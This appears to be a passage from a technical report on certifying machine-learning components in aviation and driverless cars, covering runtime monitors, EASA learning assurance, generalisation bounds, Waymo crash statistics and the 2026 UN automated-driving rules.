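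The monitors also estimate the aircraft's position, but they may not be able to replace the network. A monitor can be less accurate than the network and still be useful, because it only has to detect in time that the aircraft is nearing the runway edge. GPS can also drop out, and inertial estimates drift. Asking why the network is needed at all is still a good test of whether runtime assurance suits an application. Cofer asks whether engineers can always define a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. They probably can for a mapped runway, but a monitor for a pedestrian detector would itself have to recognise pedestrians, a task nobody could specify.

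The backup is also harder to design for an aircraft, because it cannot stop in the air. If the landing system fails, the backup might be to climb away and try again, which takes engine power, fuel and a clear path. The switching rule would have to account for all three.

If runtime assurance works, it could greatly reduce the work of recertifying an aircraft after a learned component is retrained. Cofer cites ASTM F3269-17, a standard practice for limiting the behaviour of uncrewed aircraft that contain complex functions. One aim behind the standard is to let developers change the complex function without recertifying the whole vehicle, because the safety argument would rest mainly on the monitor and the backup, which stay the same.

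### When the monitor and the network fail together

Suppose a learned controller fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses one failure in 100. If the monitor's misses are independent of the controller's failures, a dangerous failure gets past the monitor once in 100,000 hours (10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per hour).

If a tenth of the controller's failures have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, such as a low sun that dazzles the camera both the controller and monitor use, these failures get through 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ times an hour. The monitor still misses one in 100 of the rest, which adds 0.9 × 10⁻⁵. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, roughly eleven times the rate that the simple multiplication gives. Improving the monitor on the other failures hardly helps, because catching all of them would still leave 10⁻⁴.

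Cofer's design uses three different kinds of monitor, which should reduce this problem, but they are not fully independent. Like the network, the image-processing monitor needs a clear view of the runway. Its estimate also resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best available GPS or vision estimate. If a line of fresh tar caused an image-processing error without lowering that monitor's confidence, the error could spread to all three.

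Engineers can look for such links by tracing which sensors, maps and software the two channels share. Measuring the effect is much harder. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 100 of the network's real failures, a developer would need about 300 independent failures with none missed. At one failure per 1,000 hours, collecting them would take 300,000 hours. A simulator can produce failures faster, but if it draws the glare wrongly for the network, it will probably do the same for the monitor.

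This may be why runtime assurance has not settled the certification question. A US final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), assesses runtime assurance among other techniques and still calls for new AI-specific standards and significant advances in certification.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

How often the network fails matters even with a monitor. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed learning assurance partly through two projects with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up whose neural network finds runways in camera images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) is an extended version of the second project's report.

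The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also studied Daedalean's landing system, which was meant to help pilots of small aircraft when GPS or other navigation fails. According to AVweb (2022), the FAA used the study to assess the W-shaped process, and in flight tests the system recognised both runways from its training data and new ones. Recognising new runways is better evidence of generalisation than recognising familiar ones, but flight tests alone cannot show that misses are rare enough.

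In the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA defines learning assurance as the planned, systematic work of showing that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements and perform well enough on new data. The W consists of two Vs, one for the trained model and one for the version installed on the aircraft. For a taxiing network, the steps would be:

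1. **Requirements:** The developers set performance requirements and define the ODD, with ranges for conditions such as brightness, rain and camera vibration.
2. **Data:** They collect and label images, and divide them into a training set, a validation set for choosing between candidate models, and a test set.
3. **Training:** They train models and pick one using the validation set.
4. **Verification of the trained model:** They measure its performance on the test set, and check how it copes with noise, bad weather and images from outside the ODD.
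5. **Implementation:** They freeze the model and convert it for the aircraft's computer, which may use less precise arithmetic.
6. **Verification of the installed model:** They repeat the tests on the converted model and investigate any difference.
7. **Review of the verification:** They check that the data and tests really covered the requirements and the ODD.

Much of this resembles AMLAS, but the second V also addresses the problem that a property of the trained network may not hold for the program on the aircraft. EASA warns that if developers change the model because it failed on the separate test set, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design. Developers may be tempted to avoid this extra work.

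Nobody can test every combination of conditions. EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the data points in each. With ten conditions and ten ranges for each, there are ten billion boxes. EASA also asks developers to cover all pairs of conditions when they evaluate performance, which in this example means 4,500 combinations. That is feasible, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when a low sun, a wet surface and worn paint are combined.

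### What a generalisation bound promises

EASA also asks developers for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a model may perform in use than in development. In symbols, it has the form

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

where E_in is the error measured in development, E_out is the expected error in use, ε is the largest gap the developer will tolerate, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the two error rates differ by less than one percentage point with a probability of more than 95 per cent.

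One classic bound depends on the number of training examples, n, and on the VC dimension, d. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples for which a family of models can reproduce every possible assignment of two labels, so it measures how easily the models could simply memorise. The bound is

gap < √[(d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

Suppose d is 10,000, which is modest for a neural network, and the developer has 100,000 training images. With δ = 0.05, the gap could be as large as 0.55. A network that was wrong about 2 per cent of its training images might then be wrong about more than half the images in use. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

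Developers can get a much tighter bound from a large test set, because that bound does not depend on the size of the network. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the gap is at most √[ln(2/δ) / 2n] for n test images, with confidence 1 − δ. About 18,400 images are enough to keep the gap within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence.

That calculation assumes the images are independent, but video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 18,400 images in about ten minutes, and they may all show the same runway under the same cloud. If the frames came from 100 separate taxi runs, it would be safer to count them as 100 samples, and the gap would grow to about 14 percentage points. A developer would need 18,400 independent runs to reduce the gap to one point again.

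Near-duplicates can also undermine the separation between training and test data. EASA says the two sets should have no data point in common for safety-related uses. Putting frame 500 in the training set and frame 501 in the test set technically satisfies that rule, even though the two images are nearly identical. Splitting the data by run, or preferably by airport, would give a more realistic test.

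The bound also assumes that images in use come from the same distribution as the test images. Cofer's morning-only network could have had an excellent bound for mornings, but it would not have applied at other times of day. Finally, the bound concerns average error. An error rate of 1 per cent may be harmless if the errors are scattered, but they could all fall in the few minutes when the sun is directly ahead.

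### The draft standard and the regulators

The joint EUROCAE and SAE committee behind AIR6988 is turning these ideas into the standard ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, gave a target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot.

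The draft introduces the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models plus the data processing they need to run. For a taxiing network, this would include the code that shrinks the camera image and converts the network's output to metres and degrees. Engineers assure the constituent as a whole, because an error in shrinking the image could make a good network's estimates wrong. Existing standards still apply to the aircraft system around the constituent and to the ordinary software and hardware that implement it.

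As described in the slides, the first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. Developers cannot use it for components above DAL C, the level for failures whose effects are major but not hazardous or catastrophic. Reinforcement learning is left to a later issue, and EUROCAE is targeting June 2027 for a report on the gaps in that area. Reinforcement learning is difficult to cover because a component trained by reward has no labelled right answers to compare with its own, and its actions affect which situations it encounters next.

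The committee treats an installed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, which fits the conventional view that software faults are systematic. But it also ties safety to performance thresholds and accepted error, so a "correct" model may still misjudge some images. The draft therefore combines both sides of the dispute over whether a learned component's errors are random or systematic, without resolving it.

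EASA's rules are also unfinished. On 10 November 2025, the agency published NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal for applying the EU AI Act's requirements in aviation (EASA, 2026). It covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, for individual areas of aviation, was still to come. EASA also released a draft third issue of its guidance in June, adding reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

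The FAA has taken a more gradual approach. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes how the agency works out requirements with individual applicants. Collins, for example, replaced a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude with a small neural network that only advises the pilot, and the FAA agreed on a way to certify the network at DAL D.

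Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA thinks the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The agency wants measured evidence about the model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover valid inputs. SMIRK supports the FAA's point, since its developers completed every AMLAS stage and the detector still rejected too many images of a construction worker. But an assessor cannot tell from the finished model whether near-copies of the test images were in its training data, and so also needs evidence about the development process.

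### Is the cap at DAL C justified?

EASA's guidance sets a similar cap for aircraft, initially excluding learned components at DAL A or B. It does so because operating experience is limited and there is not yet an accepted way to meet some of the harder objectives at those levels, such as those on generalisation bounds. If a network alone guided landings in fog, its failure could kill everyone on board, so a bound of one percentage point on its average error would be far too loose. The cap also lets regulators find weaknesses in learning assurance on systems that are less likely to kill anyone.

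The main argument against the cap is that it applies the same limit to very different networks. Some learned components imitate a calculation that engineers already have, as the ACAS Xu networks imitate a table. Developers can then compute the correct output for as many independently chosen inputs as they like, and a verifier may be able to check the whole input range. Most objections to camera networks are much weaker for these components. The ACAS Xu prototype did allow near collisions, but analysis revealed them, so an assessor could have rejected the prototype on that evidence without a cap.

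Keeping a learned system out of aircraft would also lead to more deaths if the system would prevent more accidents than it caused. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, mention helicopters that could detect unforeseen obstacles and recalculate a safe path. Manufacturers have an obvious interest in this argument, and it requires a credible estimate of the accidents the system would cause. There is no such estimate for camera networks at the higher levels.

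The cap therefore seems right for a network like TaxiNet but too strict for a small network that approximates a known calculation. Regulators could consider allowing such small networks above DAL C case by case, provided the developers also verify the behaviour of the complete system.

Lifting the cap for camera networks will take more than accumulated flight experience. A million flight hours without a failure would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. For large airliners, a catastrophic failure should normally occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Developers would have to close that gap another way, most plausibly with an independent monitor and backup. Conventional practice can allow a lower assurance level for one part when an independent part protects against its failure. EASA's 2024 guidance rules this out for items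 inside a machine learning constituent, so developers cannot use a monitor to lower the level required of the network.

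## What crash counts can show about Waymo's driverless fleet

Learned systems for aircraft have been used too little in service to show how often they fail, but driverless cars now have a long record on public roads. Waymo runs driverless taxis whose software uses learned components to recognise other road users and predict their movements. According to Waymo, its fleet had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

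| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault, and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo.

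### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles, and it leaves out freeways because its own freeway mileage is still small. Crowded districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights each district's human crash rate by the district's share of Waymo's miles. If a tenth of those miles are in a dense city centre, the human crash rate there gets a tenth of the weight. Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

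The benchmark counts every vehicle involved in a crash instead of counting each crash once. An average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the total mileage of all vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, whereas federal rules require robotaxi companies to report even minor ones. Waymo uses a US government estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, which raises the injury benchmark by 47 per cent (1/0.68 = 1.47). Without this correction, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74 per cent below the benchmark instead of 82 per cent. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city. It does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons understate its advantage if human drivers leave some of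 these crashes unreported too.

### Three serious crashes

The 95 per cent figure comes from very few crashes. Before rounding, the reduction is 94.82 per cent, which Waymo equates to 55 fewer crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had about 55/0.9482 = 58 serious crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had three. The figures for individual cities imply that one of the three was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

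With only three crashes, chance matters a lot. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k crashes is e^(−μ)μᵏ/k!, where μ is the expected number. The exact 95 per cent interval for μ runs from the value at which three or more crashes would have a probability of 2.5 per cent to the value at which three or fewer would. These values are 0.62 and 8.77. Dividing them by the 58 crashes expected at the human rate gives 1 to 15 per cent of that rate, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent.

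The count may also be incomplete. Waymo includes a crash only if the police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Waymo's published figures to December 2025 already implied about three serious crashes, so the next 100 million miles added none. Good driving, luck or missing reports could explain this. In June 2026 an SUV hit a stationary Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the federal report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The one serious crash counted in Phoenix is probably the one that killed a motorcyclist in 2025, so the count apparently omits the Scottsdale crash. Adding it would lower the reduction from 95 to 93 per cent. The interval would reach the human benchmark only if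 Waymo had more than 40 serious crashes, so a few late additions would not change the conclusion.

### How many miles a claim needs

The calculation is simpler when there have been no failures. If a fleet has λ failures per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is about e^(−λn). To rule out a rate of λ with 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be no higher than 0.05. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 shows that the fleet must drive about 3/λ miles without a failure.

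*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, applied this to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

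Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, but its cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area described a collision in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. A speeding driver had hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of another empty Waymo, and a second vehicle then struck the rider and drove off. Waymo said its car was yielding to a pedestrian during a right turn (quoted in Boing Boing, 2025).

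Both crashes count, even though other people's driving seems to have caused them, because the human figures also include drivers who were not at fault. With two failures, the 3.00 in the formula becomes 6.30.

| Human benchmark | Rate | Miles needed with no failures | Miles needed with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury, Waymo's cities | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million | 1.7 million |
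| Serious injury or death, Waymo's cities | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million | 30 million |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, matched areas | 2.2 per 100 million miles | 136 million | 286 million |
| Road deaths, whole US | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | 578 million |

The matched rate is a better comparison than the national one because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes on similar roads. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reports that human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in four of Waymo's five areas. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have been involved in about six. If it was involved in exactly two, the probability of two or fewer at the human rate is about 6 per cent, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold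 for statistical significance. Waymo also says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

One more crash would noticeably change this calculation. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo, and that he died. The crash happened after the period Waymo's figures cover and outside the five areas they include.

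Measuring a death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent needs about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. Waymo drives a little over 4 million miles a week, so it would take about 40 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock's calculation approximates the Poisson distribution with a bell curve, which works for 96 deaths but not for two. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several mileage estimates for using that approximation and proposes a method for between zero and ten fatal crashes.

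### Conservative Bayesian inference

The mileage formula leaves out what engineers already knew about the cars. Bayesian inference combines that prior knowledge with the miles driven, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify a belief that detailed. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely by software-reliability researchers at City, University of London, requires the assessor to state much less. It then calculates the result for the least favourable belief that fits those statements.

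Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident, from the safety case and earlier tests, that the cars' failure rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. In the least favourable case, that 90 per cent all sits at exactly a tenth of the human rate, where a clean record is less likely than at any lower rate. The other 10 per cent sits just above the human rate, where a clean record is more likely than at any higher rate and therefore does least to rule out a dangerous car. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the cars are no worse than humans is at least

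θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

where θ is the prior confidence (0.9), p is the human rate and ε is a tenth of it. With the national death rate as p, 76 million miles bring this to 95 per cent, compared with 275 million when the assessor ignores prior knowledge. A prior confidence of only 50 per cent would save nothing, since the assessor would need 300 million miles.

If Waymo's 271.3 million miles had included no fatal crashes, confidence would have risen from 90 to 99 per cent. With two, it falls to 56 per cent at most, because cars with a tenth of the national rate would rarely have had two. Replacing the national rate with the matched benchmark of 2.2 per 100 million miles raises that limit to 95 per cent. Choosing the right human benchmark therefore affects the result more here than driving another hundred million miles would.

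The method accounts for how little the assessor knows, but it still needs a number for the prior confidence, which a safety case like SMIRK's does not supply. It is most useful for showing how much of a claim depends on that judgement.

### Accelerated simulation

Most miles are uneventful, so researchers can avoid a great deal of driving by simulating only the dangerous parts. The usual technique, importance sampling, makes dangerous behaviour much more common in the simulator than it is on real roads, then gives each crash a smaller weight to compensate.

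For example, suppose one driver in 10,000 cuts in dangerously in real traffic, and the simulator makes half of drivers do so. Each resulting crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 1,000 simulated encounters produce ten crashes, the estimated real rate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000, or two crashes per million encounters. An ordinary simulation would need about five million encounters to produce ten crashes.

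Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to behave dangerously. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so the algorithm learned from the few decisions that affect whether a crash happens. On a test track where a real car reacted to simulated traffic, they reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. If the same speed-up applied to measuring deaths, 275 million miles would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000.

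The weights are accurate only if the traffic model is. If one driver in 2,000 cuts in dangerously, the estimate in the example is five times too low, and running more simulations would not correct it. The estimate also leaves out any event that the simulator cannot produce. If the model did not include pedestrians thrown from other cars, the estimate would have left out the danger in the Cruise crash, however much the simulation was sped up. Simulated sensors can add further error if they detect objects more clearly than real ones do.

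Members of the same research group later assessed Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system passed 6 of 14 tests of driving competence and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. The assessment also found previously unknown dangerous scenarios. This is good evidence that testing before deployment can reject a bad system. It shows little about how accurate the method would be for a good one, because a car that crashes every 330 miles would fail ordinary road testing within days. A more demanding check would be to predict Waymo's crash rate from simulation and compare the prediction with Waymo's actual crash record.

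### Software updates, new cities and freeways

Many versions of the software drove the 271.3 million miles, so a large part of the record may not apply to the current one. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, that splitting the total by release would leave too little data for each, and that safety researchers commonly pool versions when they study features such as automatic braking. It also says it evaluates every new release before approving it.

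Pooling crash data across releases is a reasonable way to judge whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but it doesn't show whether the latest release is safe. At 4 million miles a week, a release would need about three and a half weeks without a serious crash to show that it beats the human benchmark for serious injuries, and about eight months without a fatal crash to do the same for deaths. Waymo may well have replaced it by then. The pooled record is better evidence about Waymo's process for approving releases, which has so far let through no change bad enough to show up in the totals.

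New cities raise a similar problem. Waymo (2026) reported no serious crashes in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where it would have expected 1.2 from human drivers. Human drivers would also have had none about 30 per cent of the time (e^(−1.2) = 0.30), so this result is only weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes. Atlanta's lower rates of injuries and airbag deployments are more informative because they are statistically significant. But all five areas have mild winters and, according to the company, no appreciable snow.

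The comparison excludes freeways. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane just past the entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV steering round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

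This crash would not have counted even on an ordinary street. Waymo includes only crashes in which something touches its car, because police records do not list vehicles that nothing touched. The rule applies equally to Waymo's cars and human drivers, but it leaves out crashes that a car contributes to without being touched, which may be more common with robotaxis than with human drivers. Waymo says its figures cover the danger of its cars stopping unexpectedly, but they do so only when another vehicle hits the stopped car.

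### Independent analyses

Waymo chooses the outcomes, the benchmark and the corrections, and supplies the mileage. It also publishes the crash identifiers and its methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. Some of this work appears in peer-reviewed papers, such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. Critics cited by Quartz still want more evaluation by people independent of the company.

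Teoh and colleagues read federal reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each. They did this instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that they judged would have led to a call, in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent interval, 60 to 75 per cent). For injury crashes, Waymo's rate was 81 per cent lower.

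The IIHS study's overall results are close to Waymo's, but it used very different benchmarks. For injury crashes in the San Francisco area, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. The IIHS study used the whole urban area and made no correction for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's current injury rate of 0.67 is only 55 per cent below the overall IIHS benchmark of 1.49. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its rate includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police, but it suggests that even an unfavourable benchmark would not reverse the result. It also shows that Waymo's narrow statistical intervals leave out much of the real uncertainty.

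Teoh and colleagues noted another advantage for Waymo, which is that nearly half of its cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. That is a convincing reply to the idea that empty cars explain most of the difference.

Insurance claims are a further check because they depend partly on who was to blame. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers generally, and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent cars. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is not independent.

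Even a fair comparison with the average driver may set too low a standard, as Streetsblog USA (2026) argues. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so it cannot calculate a crash rate for them. The average is the right benchmark for deciding whether the service has reduced harm on today's roads, but not for deciding whether a particular crash was acceptable.

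### Failures that the average hides

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Humanoid Liability, a website on robot incidents, describes this as the company's most serious regulatory problem of the year. A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count. If a child stepped out during one in 10,000 of these violations, the fleet could pass thousands of buses before the fault appeared in the injury figures, whereas a test with one parked bus could reveal it in minutes. Conventional assessment suits this problem better than crash counts do, because the law specifies exactly what a driver must do and an engineer can test for it.

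In January 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off, causing minor injuries. The car braked from 17 to 6 mph before the impact, and Waymo says a human driver could not have slowed as quickly. Understanding AI points out that the speed limit there was 25 mph, but that a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. Here the reduction was 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225, so a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped short of the child if it had started braking at the same point. Waymo's claim is about how the car reacted once the child appeared and does not settle whether it should have been going more slowly outside a school. The NTSB has opened an investigation.

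Individual crash reports show patterns like these more clearly than counts do. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and most of the rest also involved clear mistakes by other people. Where the Waymo may have contributed, it usually did so by stopping in a bad place or for too long. In Scottsdale, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. A rule to stay still after a collision would have protected the woman under the Cruise taxi, but it would have prolonged the harm in Scottsdale. Engineers would need to supplement such a rule with a quick way for a remote assistant or rescuer to order a small, safe movement.

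### What Waymo relies on before deployment

These crash statistics could not have justified the first driverless trip. Miles with a human supervisor are an imperfect substitute, because the supervisor intervenes in the situations that matter most, and engineers then have to work out what the car would have done. The public therefore shares the road with driverless cars while Waymo gathers the evidence. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars only slightly safer than humans prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That argument requires the cars to be at least slightly safer than humans at the start, when nobody can yet prove it from road data.

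Waymo acknowledges that its crash comparison does not determine whether the cars are "safe enough". It makes that decision before each release, using acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how the company operates it. Waymo then argues in a safety case that this process is adequate. For part of the evidence, it compares the software's collision avoidance with that of a modelled driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average human driver.

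Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations covered only crashes that human drivers had, so they cannot reveal new kinds of crash that a robotaxi might cause, such as the one on US 101.

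The road record can still be used to test these earlier judgements, as Waymo does, but the test would be more convincing if the company published a predicted crash rate before each major expansion. Outsiders can make such comparisons only for companies that publish their mileage, which US companies have no duty to do. Teoh and colleagues had the data to calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, and they want every operator to report its miles by month and location. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

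## The 2026 UN rules for driverless vehicles

Waymo decides for itself whether each software release is safe enough. Under new UN rules, manufacturers in many countries will have to justify such decisions to a public authority. WP.29, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations, adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. They rely mainly on a safety case rather than the fixed tests used in older vehicle rules.

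### Two rules under two treaties

WP.29 adopted two texts with much the same requirements, because its members belong to two treaties.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty. Countries that apply the regulation use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle type before anyone may sell it, and the other countries normally accept the result. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheeled vehicles as covered. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the least automated cars covered are those that drive themselves in some situations, such as on a motorway, and hand control back to the driver in others. The rules do not cover ordinary driver assistance.

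Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. It places duties on governments, and manufacturers have to follow it only where national law adopts it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start bringing some or all of the text into its own rules, but can decline if it explains why in writing. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China's representative told the UN working group the country had drafted a national version with more detailed provisions.

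No authority has approved a vehicle under Regulation No. 185, because the regulation is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect about a month later. But a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027.

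### What a manufacturer must supply

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the standard requires automated driving systems to be free of unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning the responsibilities, procedures and training it uses to manage risk from development until the vehicles leave service. According to Sidley, the draft includes regular independent audits, both internal and external. Uber's driverless-car division had no safety department and no formal safety plan in 2018, so an auditor could have failed it without looking at any software. Such an audit shows little about whether a particular detector works.

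The safety case starts from a description of the operational design domain (ODD), including places, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The manufacturer must then identify the hazards, show how the design deals with them, and argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The driving requirements are mostly qualitative. For example, in the draft Sidley quotes, when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Uber's software would have broken that rule, because it was designed to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the impact.

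The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can cover thousands of dangerous encounters, track tests show how the real car behaves in a few of them, and public roads present situations that nobody thought to include in the other tests.

Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and update its hazard analysis. The European Commission has proposed adding indicators of near misses and risky behaviour, which can reveal problems before a crash. It tested two indicators on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports scores of 0.883 for distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for time to collision. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of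 normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Neither indicator would have revealed that Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, so a manufacturer would also need indicators for traffic violations.

Each vehicle must also carry a data recorder that produces output in a standard format. An amendment proposed in May, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), set image recording to run from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In the Cruise crash, the seven seconds after the first impact would have covered most of the dragging, but not the moment the taxi came to rest.

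### How to show that a simulation is credible

A manufacturer could make almost any system look safe in a simulator with good weather and perfect sensors. Earlier UN work therefore assesses simulations on five properties: what they can represent, how accurately they reproduce measurements, whether their data and code are sound, what skills their users need, and whether they suit the claim they are meant to support. The 2024 UN rule on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, already includes an annex on these assessments. For the new rules, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposed June 2026 amendment under which manufacturers would document the scope and limits of every set of simulation tools they use.

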